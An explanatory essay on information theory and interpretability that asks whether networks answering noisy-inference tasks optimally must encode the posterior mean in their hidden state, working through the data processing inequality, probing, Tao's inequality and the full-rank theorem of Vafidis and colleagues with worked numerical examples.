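# Does optimal inference from noisy observations force a network's hidden state to encode the posterior mean?

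## From hidden variable to network output: the basic concepts

A neural network that infers something from noisy measurements turns them into a pattern of internal activations, its hidden state, and then turns the hidden state into an output. Bayes' rule combines the measurements with background knowledge into a probability distribution over the unknown quantity. This distribution determines the best possible answer to any question about that quantity, so it provides a precise standard for the output. It is less clear what optimal output implies about the hidden state. *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) argues that a network which answers enough yes/no questions optimally must carry an estimate of the unknown quantity in its hidden state. There are similar arguments for other tasks, often using the data processing inequality, a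 result from information theory. How much these arguments can establish depends on how a few terms are defined.

### The chain

The setting has four parts:

x* → X → Z → output

The hidden variable x* is a quantity in the world that the network never receives directly. It may be one number or a list of D numbers, such as the two coordinates of an object on a table (D = 2). The arrow from x* to X represents measurement, which produces t noisy observations, written together as X. For Vafidis and colleagues, each observation equals x* plus independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate. A fixed map then transforms each observation before the network reads it. The map may be highly nonlinear, but it never sends two different observations to the same point, so it loses no information. The arrow from X to Z represents the network's processing, which produces the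 hidden state Z, the network's activations after it has read all t observations. The last arrow is the readout, the function that turns Z into the output.

In a chain of this form, called a Markov chain, Z does not depend any further on x* once X is fixed. This holds even though training may have fitted the network's weights to the values that x* usually takes, because the weights are the same on every trial and so contain no information about the value of x* on any particular trial.

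The output must also depend on X only through Z. This holds by construction in a recurrent network that computes its output from its final state. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, it depends on which activations are chosen as Z. Later layers can use activations at many word positions, so if Z is only the activations at one position in a middle layer, the input can usually affect the output without passing through Z. An argument that infers properties of the state from the output therefore does not apply to those activations alone.

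### The posterior mean and the maximum likelihood estimate

The prior is the probability distribution of x* before any observation. The likelihood is the probability of the observations for each candidate value of x*. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product to sum to one. The result is the posterior, the distribution of x* given X.

The posterior mean, E[x* | X], is the average of x* under the posterior. It is the best single guess under squared error, and the reason fits on one line. For a one-dimensional x* and any guess a,

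E[(x* − a)² | X] = Var(x* | X) + (a − E[x* | X])²

Only the last term depends on the guess, and it is zero when a is the posterior mean. The best guess is different under other penalties (for absolute error, it is the posterior median), so "the best estimate" is defined only once a penalty is chosen. The maximum likelihood estimate is the value of x* that makes the observations most probable, and it does not depend on the prior.

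Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in the textbook *Information Theory*, work out the simplest case, a single observation X with noise variance σ² and a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance s. The maximum likelihood estimate is X itself. The posterior mean is

s / (s + σ²) · X

which lies closer to zero. If both variances equal 1 and the observation is 2, the maximum likelihood estimate is 2 and the posterior mean is 1. If the prior variance is 100, the posterior mean rises to about 1.98. More observations narrow the gap as well, since averaging t of them cuts the noise variance to σ²/t.

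The maximum likelihood estimate and the posterior mean are equal when the prior is flat over the whole space and the noise is Gaussian. Under a flat prior, the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood. The maximum likelihood estimate is the peak of that shape and the posterior mean is its centre of mass, and for a Gaussian both are at the average of the observations. If the likelihood were lopsided, the two estimates would differ even under a flat prior. Vafidis and colleagues derive their posterior "assuming no prior", which is why they can treat the sample mean μ(t) as both the maximum likelihood estimate and the optimal estimate.

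In the Gaussian example with a fixed number of observations, the posterior mean and the maximum likelihood estimate differ only by a constant factor. Any state that yields one yields the other after rescaling, so finding the posterior mean in such a network is no evidence that the network encodes it rather than the maximum likelihood estimate.

### The data processing inequality

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty is the entropy H, and the mutual information between x* and X is

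I(x*; X) = H(x*) − H(x* | X)

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero when the two variables are independent. In the Gaussian example it equals ½ log₂(1 + s/σ²) bits, so when s = σ², one observation gives half a bit and 15 observations together give two bits. Mutual information also doesn't depend on format, since any one-to-one transformation of X leaves it unchanged.

The proof of the data processing inequality needs one more quantity. The conditional mutual information I(x*; X | Z) is the dependence that remains between x* and X once Z is known. It too is never negative, and it is zero exactly when x* and X are independent given Z. The chain rule for mutual information lets one count the information in a pair by taking either member first and adding whatever the other contributes. Applied to the pair (X, Z), it gives two expansions of the same quantity:

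I(x*; X, Z) = I(x*; X) + I(x*; Z | X)

I(x*; X, Z) = I(x*; Z) + I(x*; X | Z)

The term I(x*; Z | X) is zero, because in the chain Z depends on x* only through X. Equating the two lines leaves

I(x*; X) = I(x*; Z) + I(x*; X | Z)

and since the last term cannot be negative, I(x*; Z) ≤ I(x*; X). That is the data processing inequality. The proof also gives the size of the loss. It is I(x*; X | Z), the amount that the raw observations could still add for someone who already had the state.

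Equality therefore holds exactly when I(x*; X | Z) = 0, provided the quantities are finite. (Noise usually makes them finite, whereas a continuous variable observed without noise carries infinite information about itself.) When equality holds, x* and X are independent given Z, so Z is by definition a sufficient statistic. Polyanskiy and Wu call a statistic sufficient if one could generate the observations from it, by some random procedure, without knowing x*. They show that this is equivalent to equality in the data processing inequality for every prior.

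The words "for every possible prior" matter for networks because a network is usually trained on data from only one prior. Suppose x* has two coordinates and the second is always zero in training. If the noise is independent across coordinates, a state that drops the second coordinate of every observation loses no information about x* under that prior. It is still not a sufficient statistic in the textbook sense, because it would lose information under a prior where the second coordinate varies.

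For Gaussian noise of known size the sample mean is sufficient. Write X̄ for the average of t one-dimensional observations. Then

Σ (Xᵢ − x*)² = Σ (Xᵢ − X̄)² + t (X̄ − x*)²

The likelihood depends on x* only through the left-hand side, and on the right-hand side x* appears only in the term with X̄. The scatter of the observations around their average does not help infer x*, so a network can discard it. This holds for Gaussian noise but not for every distribution. If the observations are uniform between 0 and an unknown upper limit, the sufficient statistic that Polyanskiy and Wu give is the largest observation.

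A sufficient statistic can contain much more information than estimation requires. The full list of observations is sufficient, and so is any one-to-one scrambling of it. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. The sample mean is minimal in the Gaussian case, and the full list cannot be recovered from it. The full list matters for the question about networks, though the textbook sets it aside as uninteresting, because a network that merely copies its inputs into its hidden state preserves all the information about x* without estimating anything.

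### Which way the inequality points

Applied to the whole chain, the inequality gives

I(x*; output) ≤ I(x*; Z) ≤ I(x*; X)

The hidden state can contain no more information about x* than the observations provide, and the only information it must contain is what the network needs to produce its output.

The distance between the bounds can be large. For example, with a Gaussian prior and noise, both of variance 1, 15 observations together carry two bits about x*. If the network only has to report whether x* is above zero, its answer can carry at most one bit. The best answer carries about 0.74 bits, because the noise sometimes makes it wrong. The inequality therefore allows the state to carry anywhere from 0.74 to two bits. A network that reduced its 15 observations to one binary value would give the same answers as a network that stored them all.

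The data processing inequality does not by itself show that an optimal network's state contains everything the observations reveal about x*. Proving this requires showing that the output already carries all of that information, which makes the lower bound on the state's information equal to the upper bound. The full-rank theorem of Vafidis and colleagues does this for networks that output exact probabilities for enough different yes/no questions.

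Even when the bounds meet, they fix only an amount of information. The form in which the state holds it is a separate matter.

### Three meanings of "encode"

Researchers can mean different things when they write that a hidden state encodes an estimate, and each claim needs different evidence. They may mean that some function, however complicated, recovers the estimate from the state. They may mean that a linear map (a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant) recovers it. Or they may mean that the network uses the estimate, so that changing it inside the state would change the output.

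Researchers usually test claims about recovery with a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations while the network is left unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A linear probe tests for linear recovery, while a more flexible probe, itself a small neural network, tests for something closer to recovery by any function. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), an arbitrarily powerful probe measures mutual information.

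Being recoverable by some function is a weak property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that if BERT, a language model, maps sentences one-to-one to internal vectors, as the paper assumes, those vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. This follows without running a probe. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but are useless to a reader who cannot decrypt them. The paper defines a measure that counts only the information a limited class of readers can extract. Computation can increase this usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for it.

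Recovering an estimate with a linear map is a stricter requirement than recovering it with any function. Suppose the estimate is an angle θ, spread evenly over a full circle, and the state holds it as the pair (cos θ, sin θ). An arctangent recovers θ perfectly, but the best linear map explains only 6/π², about 61 percent, of its variance. A linear probe would therefore give a mediocre fit even though the state contains all the information about θ.

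The gap between information and linear access also appears in real networks. Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes to the layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to identify the object in each picture. The probe's error fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last layer they probed, although no layer can contain more information about the object than the pixels do. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) likewise describes how a linear probe's estimate of the mutual information can rise from layer to layer while the true value falls. The later layers rearrange the remaining information into a form that a weighted sum can extract.

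A probe alone can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds, because that is a causal claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of test for it. A researcher can erase the direction that the probe found and check whether the output gets worse, or can transplant the activations along that direction from one input to another and check whether the output changes to match. Erasure is better at showing use than at ruling it out, because if the output stays the same, the network may still be using a second copy of the information elsewhere.

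How well a probe recovers information from activations can be a poor guide to whether the network uses that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, transplanting the activations at the objects' positions flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations at those positions, but transplanting them no longer affected the answer.

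Researchers disagree about which of these findings justifies saying that a network "encodes" a variable. Barez and colleagues accept "encoded" to describe what a good probe result shows. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are stricter. In their example, a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether a language model will refuse a request. They accept this as evidence that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. Vafidis and colleagues write that the state "must encode" the sample mean. Their proof shows that the sample mean is a deterministic function of the state, so some function can recover it. They argue separately for linear recovery, with an extra assumption about the readout, and the theorem does not address whether the network uses the sample mean.

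### Why researchers want a theorem

Finding a quantity in a network with a probe does not show why it is there. The network may have learned to represent it during training, or it may already have been present in the inputs. In one experiment, Alain and Bengio probed a network with random, untrained weights on images of handwritten digits. The random layers cut the probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent. A researcher who saw only the 2 percent error might have concluded that the network had learned to recognise digits.

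Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, would therefore like to know which quantities a network must encode. A proof that every network with optimal outputs encodes a certain estimate would apply across architectures and training methods, and it would let researchers predict the probe's result. The proof would have to show more than that some function can recover the estimate from the hidden state, because this is already possible when the hidden state is just a copy of the inputs.

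Such a theorem would also make failed probes more informative. Barez and colleagues warn against inferring from a probe's low accuracy that a property is absent, because the probe may be too weak. But if a theorem guaranteed that a linear map recovers the estimate from any optimal network, and a well-fitted linear probe failed on a network, then either the network's outputs are not optimal or another of the theorem's assumptions is false for that network.

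## One noisy quantity: when preserved information forces the posterior mean

The simplest theorem of this kind concerns a single quantity, x*, observed with noise. If a network's hidden state keeps all the information about x* in the observations, then some function of the state gives the posterior mean exactly. The proof is short and requires no assumptions about the shape of the noise, the prior or the architecture. The hard part is showing that the state keeps this information, because optimal output guarantees it only for some kinds of output.

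### The lemma

Let x* → X → Z be a Markov chain with I(x*; Z) = I(x*; X), both finite. Then, with probability one,

P(x* | Z) = P(x* | X)

and so the posterior mean E[x* | X] is a function of Z.

Equality in the data processing inequality, with finite quantities, means that x* and X are independent given Z. Adding X to Z therefore does not change the posterior:

P(x* | X, Z) = P(x* | Z)

But Z depends on x* only through X, so adding Z to X does not change the posterior either:

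P(x* | X, Z) = P(x* | X)

The left-hand sides are the same, so the right-hand sides are equal. Averaging x* under each gives E[x* | X] = E[x* | Z], which depends on Z alone.

The first step can fail when the mutual informations are infinite. Suppose a network observes x* without noise and its state keeps only |x*|. If x* is continuous, the observation and the state both have infinite mutual information with x*. The two are equal in that sense, but the state has lost the sign of x*. If the prior is symmetric about zero, the posterior mean is x* given the observation and zero given the state.

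The proof uses nothing specific to the mean, so the state also determines the posterior variance, the posterior median and the posterior probability of any event. *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference* (Györfi, Linder and Walk, 2023) calls a transformation of the data lossless if it does not increase the lowest achievable expected loss under any loss function (a rule for scoring answers). A state that satisfies the lemma is lossless in this sense, because the best answer depends only on the posterior, which is the same given the state as given the data.

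The converse of the lemma is false, because a state can determine the posterior mean without preserving the information. Let x* be 0 with probability 1/2 and +1 or −1 with probability 1/4 each, and let the observation reveal only whether x* is 0. The observation carries one bit about x*, but the posterior mean is 0 either way. A constant state therefore determines the posterior mean but preserves none of that information.

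The lemma also does not specify the form of the function, and even a state that copies the observations satisfies the premise. The lemma therefore supports only the first of the three claims about encoding, that some function recovers the estimate.

### When the state has lost a little information

No trained network preserves information perfectly, so the lemma would be of little use if it broke down at the first small loss. It does not, at least when x* is bounded. Let ε = I(x*; X | Z) be the information lost, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), and suppose x* always lies in an interval of length M. Then

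E[(E[x* | X] − E[x* | Z])²] ≤ M²ε / 2

For each observation and state, the proof compares the posterior given X with the posterior given Z, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the average of ln(P/Q) under P, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. The divergence of the first posterior from the second, averaged over all observations and states, is exactly ε.

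By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence between two distributions is d, the probabilities they give to any one event differ by at most √(d/2). Polyanskiy and Wu prove this by considering a single event, with probability p under one distribution and q under the other. Recording only whether the event happened is a form of data processing, so it cannot increase the divergence. They then use a short integral to show that the divergence between the resulting two-outcome distributions is at least 2(p − q)².

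The last step turns a bound on probabilities into a bound on means. If two distributions differ by at most δ on every event, we can turn the first into the second by moving a fraction δ of the probability a distance of at most M, so their means differ by at most Mδ. With δ = √(d/2), the squared difference between the means is at most M²d/2, and averaging over all cases replaces d with ε.

The left-hand side of the bound is also the increase in mean squared error from estimating x* from the state instead of from the observations. This follows from the earlier formula for squared error, with E[x* | Z] as the guess.

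In the experiments of Vafidis and colleagues, each coordinate of x* lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so M = 1. A loss of 0.01 nats then allows a typical (root-mean-square) gap of up to 0.07, about a quarter of the prior standard deviation of 0.29. To guarantee a typical gap of at most 0.01, the loss must be no more than 0.0002 nats. In general, guaranteeing a gap ten times smaller requires a loss a hundred times smaller.

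The inequality comes from work on graphs. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *Szemerédi's Regularity Lemma Revisited*, was looking for an information-theoretic version of a theorem about approximating large, dense graphs by much simpler objects. Tao observed that when the conditional mutual information is zero the two conditional means are equal, which is the lemma above, and then proved a version that tolerates small errors. For a quantity between −1 and 1, with ε in bits, it is

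E[ |E[x* | X] − E[x* | Z]| ] ≤ 2√ε

Tao remarked that this bound was not the best possible, but any bound that shrank to zero with ε was good enough for the graph theorem. Rudolf Ahlswede, in *The final form of Tao's inequality*, found the best constant, √(2 ln 2) or about 1.18, with a short derivation from Pinsker's inequality. Tao had required Z to be a deterministic function of X, but Ahlswede pointed out in a footnote that a Markov chain is enough, so the inequality also covers networks with internal noise.

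The squared bound, which Polyanskiy and Wu also prove, implies Ahlswede's bound. The average absolute gap is at most the square root of the average squared gap, and with M = 2 that square root is at most √(2ε) if ε is in nats, or √(2 ln 2 · ε) if it is in bits.

Ahlswede's proof that the constant cannot be improved uses a simple case. Let x* be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let the observation show the wrong sign with probability 0.4, and let the state discard the observation. The posterior mean is +0.2 or −0.2 given the observation and 0 given the state, so the gap is always 0.2. The lost information is 0.029 bits, so the inequality bounds the gap by 0.201. The ratio of the gap to the bound approaches 1 as the probability of a wrong sign approaches one half, so the worst case is a network that discards an almost uninformative observation.

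The guarantee for squared error is unusually good. Györfi and colleagues also bound the extra loss for a broad class of loss functions, and for a loss that ranges from 0 to L, their bound is L√(ε/2). With ε = 0.0002 nats, this allows an extra loss of 1 percent of the range, whereas the bound for squared error allows 0.01 percent.

A Gaussian x* can take any value, so no finite M exists and the squared bound does not apply. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) extends the bounds of Györfi and colleagues to other measures of information, some of which give tighter results. Its theorems allow an unbounded loss, but the loss's tails, as the observations vary, must be no heavier than a Gaussian's. Absolute error can meet this condition when the observations are Gaussian, but squared error generally does not, because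 the square of a Gaussian variable has heavier tails than a Gaussian. For squared error in the Gaussian case, a direct calculation in the opposite direction, from small error to preserved information, is more useful.

### Three observations and three kinds of output

Suppose x* has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, each observation has independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the network receives 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6. The maximum likelihood estimate is their average, 1.0. Precision is one divided by the variance, and the posterior precision is the sum of 1 from the prior and 3 from the observations. The posterior therefore has precision 4, variance 0.25 and standard deviation 0.5. Its mean is the precision-weighted average of the prior mean and the sample mean, (1 × 0 + 3 × 1.0)/4 = 0.75. On average, three such observations carry ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit about x*, which matches the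 halving of the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5.

Whether the state has to keep that bit depends on what the network must output.

| Output demanded | Best output here | Information about x* in the output | Does it determine the posterior mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate under squared error | 0.75 | 1 bit | Yes, it is the posterior mean |
| Posterior probability that x* > 0 | 0.933 | 1 bit | Yes, if the posterior standard deviation is known |
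| Bare yes or no to "is x* > 0?" | Yes | about 0.49 bits | No |

Under squared error, the optimal output is the posterior mean. The network computes its output from the hidden state, so the state of an optimal network determines the posterior mean. This argument needs no information theory. If the readout is linear, the posterior mean can be recovered linearly from the state, and changing the state along the readout's direction changes the output. All three claims about encoding then hold, but only because the task was to output the posterior mean.

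In this example the output also determines the rest of the posterior. In *Representation Learning in Linear Factor Models*, Montiel Olea and Velez study a model in which Gaussian measurements and a Gaussian outcome depend linearly on the same hidden factors. They prove that the conditional mean of the outcome is a sufficient representation of the measurements and suffices for the best possible decision under any loss function, not only squared error. This is because the posterior variance does not depend on the measurements, so two data sets with the same posterior mean have the same posterior. The converse of the lemma therefore holds here, although it is false in general.

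It even holds approximately. The lost information ε is the entropy of x* given the state minus its entropy given the observations. Given the observations, x* is Gaussian with variance 0.25. Given the state, its distribution may have any shape, but a Gaussian has the largest entropy for a given variance. If V is the smallest mean squared error that anyone could achieve from the state, it follows that

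ε ≤ ½ ln(V / 0.25)

The network's mean squared error is at least V, so an experimenter can use the measured error in place of V. A network whose error is 2 percent above the minimum has lost at most 0.01 nats, or about 0.014 bits of the one bit available. For a Gaussian quantity and a fixed number of observations, near-optimal estimates are therefore good evidence of preserved information.

The argument fails if the reliability of the data varies, for example if the network sometimes reads one observation and sometimes three. One observation of 1.5 and three observations averaging 1.0 both give a posterior mean of 0.75, but the posterior standard deviation is 0.71 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A network that only has to minimise squared error can represent both cases with the same state. That state still determines the posterior mean but has lost information about x*, since the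 probability that x* is above zero is 0.856 in the first case and 0.933 in the second.

**A posterior probability.** Now let the network report the exact probability that x* is above zero. Zero lies 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 posterior standard deviations below the posterior mean, so the answer is Φ(1.5) = 0.933, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than z. Because Φ is strictly increasing, one can undo it:

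posterior mean = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.933) = 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75

A number that appears to answer only a yes/no question therefore determines the posterior mean. The network's state determines that number, so it must have preserved the posterior mean too, and the lemma's premise follows from the output. For a threshold b other than zero, the same calculation gives the distance from b to the posterior mean. One such distance is enough in one dimension, but several dimensions require several questions.

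Vafidis and colleagues use this inversion, but because they assume no prior, they recover the sample mean. In the example, dropping the prior gives a posterior centred on 1.0 with standard deviation σ/√t = 0.577. The optimal report becomes Φ(1.732) = 0.958, and inverting it with 0.577 in place of 0.5 returns the sample mean, 1.0.

Either way, the inversion requires the posterior standard deviation. If the number of observations varies, a report of 0.933 could mean a posterior mean of 0.75 after three observations or 1.06 after one. The report then determines only the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, and a state could contain that ratio without containing the mean.

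Training on yes/no labels is enough to produce such reports, provided that the loss function rewards them. Vafidis and colleagues train their networks on labels of 0 or 1 with the cross-entropy loss, which charges −ln q when the network reports a probability q of "yes" and the answer is yes, and −ln(1 − q) when it is no. If the true posterior probability is p, the expected loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

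and setting its derivative to zero gives q = p. A loss that counted only wrong answers would give no reason to prefer a report of 0.933 to one of 0.6, as both mean "yes".

The inversion also depends on noise. Vafidis and colleagues point out that the distance to the threshold is guaranteed to be recoverable only if the noise is not zero. Without noise, every reported probability is exactly 0 or 1, which gives only a yes or no. Very small noise has nearly the same effect. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, three observations with an average of 1.0 would put the posterior mean 17 standard deviations above zero, and the correct report would differ from 1 by less than 10⁻⁶⁰, which is too small a difference for ordinary computer arithmetic to register.

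Even at the original noise level, the inversion is fragile far from the threshold. For posterior means of 1.5 and 2.0, the optimal reports are 0.99865 and 0.99997. A network that reported 0.999 for both would incur less than 0.001 nats of extra loss on each, and its state would not have to distinguish them. Near-optimal probability reports are therefore weaker evidence of preserved information than near-optimal estimates, although exactly optimal reports carry the same information as exactly optimal estimates.

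**A bare yes or no.** Finally, suppose the network can answer only "yes" or "no" and earns a score for each correct answer. The best rule is to say "yes" whenever the posterior mean is positive, which is right in five out of six trials on average. As in the earlier example with 15 observations, a network that kept only a single binary value could follow this rule perfectly.

Such a network's state carries about 0.49 bits about x*, roughly half of the information in the observations. Observations of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6 put it in the same state as observations with an average of 0.02, for which the posterior mean is 0.015. The best estimate of x* from the state is 0.69 after a "yes" and −0.69 after a "no", with a mean squared error of 0.52 instead of 0.25.

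Optimal answers therefore supply the lemma's premise only when the answers demanded carry the information themselves.

Yes-or-no answers alone can approximately determine the posterior mean if there are enough of them. The best answer to "is x* above b?" changes from yes to no as the threshold b rises past the posterior median, which for a Gaussian is also the posterior mean. In the example, a "yes" at 0.7 and a "no" at 0.8 place the posterior mean between those values. If a network answers optimally at thresholds spaced 0.1 apart, its state must determine the posterior mean to within 0.1, at least over the range that the thresholds cover.

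## Many yes/no questions at once: the full-rank theorem

When the hidden variable is a single number, one reported posterior probability is enough to recover the estimate. With several coordinates, one report is not enough, because it gives only the distance from one boundary, and infinitely many points lie at that distance. Vafidis and colleagues prove that several reports together determine the estimate if their boundaries face in enough different directions. The proof, which needs little more than inverting Φ as in the one-dimensional case and some linear algebra, shows that some function recovers the estimate from the state. The further claim that a linear map recovers it is only approximately true, and at the noise level of the paper's own experiments the linear formula can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

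### The setting and the theorem

As before, the network receives t noisy observations of the D coordinates of x*, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, through a one-to-one map f. It then outputs answers to N yes/no questions at once. Each question has the form "is c · x* greater than b?", where c is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, c · x* is the position of x* along c, and the offset b is the boundary's position along c.

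In two dimensions, each boundary is a line. Vafidis and colleagues suggest thinking of the two coordinates as amounts of food and water on offer. The line's slope then reflects how much an animal currently prefers one to the other.

Stacking the vectors c as rows gives the boundary matrix C, with N rows and D columns. Suppose that the noise is not zero, that N is at least D, that C has full rank, and that every output equals the exact posterior probability of "yes". Then the theorem gives the sample mean μ as a function of the hidden state:

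μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ [ (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(g(Z)) + b ]

In this formula, g is the readout, so g(Z) is the list of reports, and b is the list of offsets. The theorem also shows that if g is a sigmoid or a similar S-shaped function, a linear map approximately recovers μ from Z. With many random boundaries, the directions encoding different coordinates become perpendicular, which matters mainly for the experiments.

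### From reports to distances, and from distances to a point

Without a prior, the posterior is a Gaussian centred on μ, with standard deviation σ/√t in every direction. Because this cloud is round, the position of x* along any direction c is also Gaussian, with mean c · μ and the same standard deviation. The probability that x* lies on the "yes" side of a boundary is therefore

Φ(k√t/σ), where k = c · μ − b

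The number k is the signed distance from the boundary to μ, positive on the "yes" side. Since Φ is strictly increasing, a report Ŷ gives the distance back:

k = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(Ŷ)

In their conference slides from April 2025, Vafidis and colleagues present this as the key insight: "classification estimates represent distances".

Each distance gives one linear equation, c · μ = k + b. Together, the equations are Cμ = k + b, and if C has full rank, only one μ can satisfy them.

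Take an example with two coordinates and σ/√t = 0.1. One question has c = (1, 0) and offset 0, so it asks whether the first coordinate is above zero. The other has c = (0.6, 0.8) and offset 0.1. The network reports 0.977 and 0.841. Applying Φ⁻¹ gives 2 and 1 posterior standard deviations, or distances of 0.2 and 0.1. The equations are

μ₁ = 0.2 + 0

0.6 μ₁ + 0.8 μ₂ = 0.1 + 0.1

Putting μ₁ = 0.2 into the lower equation leaves 0.8 μ₂ = 0.08, so μ = (0.2, 0.1).

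Vafidis and colleagues call this step trilateration, after the way a phone finds its position from its distances to several cell towers. Boundaries are easier to work with than towers because the points at a known signed distance from a line form another line rather than a circle, so the equations are linear.

Further questions add no information if the reports are exact. Suppose the network also reports the probability that the second coordinate is above 0.05. The distance from μ to that boundary is 0.05, half a posterior standard deviation, so the report must be Φ(0.5) = 0.691. The other two reports already determine this value. With more than D questions, the matrix (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ in the theorem gives the least-squares solution, which is the exact solution because exact reports are consistent with each other.

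The inversion uses σ/√t, so it assumes that the number of observations is known. In one dimension this was a real restriction, because the report gave only the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. An extra question can remove it. Write r for √t/σ. Then

Φ⁻¹(Ŷ) = c · (rμ) − b r

which is linear in the D coordinates of rμ and in r itself. That makes D + 1 unknowns. In the example, the three reports give 2, 1 and 0.5, and the only solution is r = 10 with μ = (0.2, 0.1) as before. This works in two dimensions unless the three boundaries meet in a single point or all run parallel. If they meet in a point, doubling both the distance of μ from that point and the posterior standard deviation leaves every report the same.

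The map f does not affect this result. Because f loses no information, the posterior and the best reports stay the same, and the formula depends only on the reports. A strongly curved f can make the right reports much harder to learn, but it doesn't change what they imply. The noise does have to enter before the map, because noise added afterwards can make observations of two different values of x* look identical.

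The proof reconstructs μ from the outputs but does not describe how the network produced them. In a footnote, Vafidis and colleagues note that a system need not compute the full posterior over x* to answer the questions. In the example, a network could keep one running average of the first coordinate and another of 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. It would compare each average with its own offset, without calculating μ₂. The state would still determine μ₂, because the two averages are another pair of coordinates for the same point.

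The formula decodes μ from the reports alone, so any change to the state that alters the decoded μ must alter at least one report. In that sense the network uses the information. But the theorem does not show that the readout depends on a separate variable μ, and a probe could find a second copy of μ elsewhere in the state, one that does not affect the reports.

### Why the boundaries must face different ways

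If the slanted boundary in the example were vertical too, both questions would have c = (1, 0), with offsets of, say, 0 and 0.1. The reports could still be 0.977 and 0.841, for distances of 0.2 and 0.1, but both would now give the same equation, μ₁ = 0.2. The points (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, −0.4) would fit the reports equally well, and adding more vertical boundaries would not distinguish them.

Counting questions is therefore not enough. In three dimensions, no two of the three boundaries with c = (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) are parallel, but none of the reports depends on the third coordinate. Full rank rules out all such cases, because the vectors c then span the whole space.

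The theorem needs full rank, because without it an optimal network need not encode all of μ. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) defines the coarsest sufficient state for a set of tasks as the one that merges two inputs exactly when every task has the same answer for both. If the tasks are exact probability reports after a fixed number of observations, this state merges two sets of observations whenever they give the same Cμ. With full rank, they give the same Cμ only if they give the same μ, so the coarsest sufficient state is μ itself, up to relabelling. With the two vertical boundaries, it is μ₁, so a network could discard the second coordinate of every observation and still make perfect reports.

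Meng and colleagues also prove that adding tasks can never make the required state coarser. One extra question about the second coordinate would therefore force the missing part of μ into the state, and the network could not drop it later unless some questions were removed.

Full rank either holds or fails, but the accuracy with which we can recover μ varies continuously. Suppose the two boundaries are 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) apart, with c = (1, 0) and c = (0.995, 0.0998). Full rank holds, but to find μ₂ we have to subtract 0.995 μ₁ from the measured distance to the slanted boundary and divide by 0.0998. Dividing by 0.0998 multiplies any error by about ten, so an error of 0.01 in that distance becomes an error of 0.1 in μ₂. When both distances have independent errors of equal size, the typical error in μ is about ten times as large as with perpendicular boundaries. Satellite navigation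 has the same problem when the visible satellites are close together in the sky.

Two lines with random directions in the plane are within 0.1 radian of parallel about 6 percent of the time. Extra questions help considerably, because many random lines are unlikely to all be nearly parallel. Near-parallel lines matter for every trained network because they magnify its errors, but an exactly optimal network has no errors to magnify.

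### Exact probabilities, and the noise they need

In the theorem, "optimal" means that each output equals the posterior probability of "yes" given the observations. This is a much stronger requirement than achieving the highest possible accuracy.

In the example, a network is as accurate as possible if it answers "yes" to each question whenever μ lies on the "yes" side. Its answers depend only on which of four regions contains μ, so two bits of state are enough. The points (0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4) lie in the same region, so the network need not distinguish them. *Dynamics to decision* (2026), a mathematical study of classifiers, defines the two standards separately. Under its assumptions, a probability map that is optimal over the whole population equals the true posterior at every input. The decision boundary is only the set of inputs where that probability is 1/2, so a correct boundary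 does not determine the probabilities elsewhere.

Exact probabilities are sufficient but not necessary for the state to determine μ. An overconfident network might double every distance before applying Φ, so that its reports in the example are Φ(4) = 0.99997 and Φ(2) = 0.977. It is still as accurate as possible, and its state still determines μ because halving the distances undoes the distortion. But the theorem's formula, applied to these reports, returns (0.4, 0.075) instead of (0.2, 0.1). To recover μ with the formula, a researcher would need to know how the network was miscalibrated.

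Real networks with matching accuracy can also differ greatly. Meng and colleagues compared nine pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 categories. One network in each pair had an extra training objective. On the original task, the two networks' scores differed by only 0.0036 on average. When the researchers replaced the readouts with new ones trained on a few examples of other tasks, the networks with the extra objective scored 0.17 higher.

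The requirement of non-zero noise follows from the same distinction. Without noise, the exact probabilities are all 0 or 1, as in one dimension, and the formula for k becomes zero times infinity. The reports then show only which region between the boundaries contains x*. In the plane, 24 lines create at most 301 regions. A network could therefore answer all 24 questions perfectly with a state of just over eight bits, even though its noiseless observations specify x* exactly.

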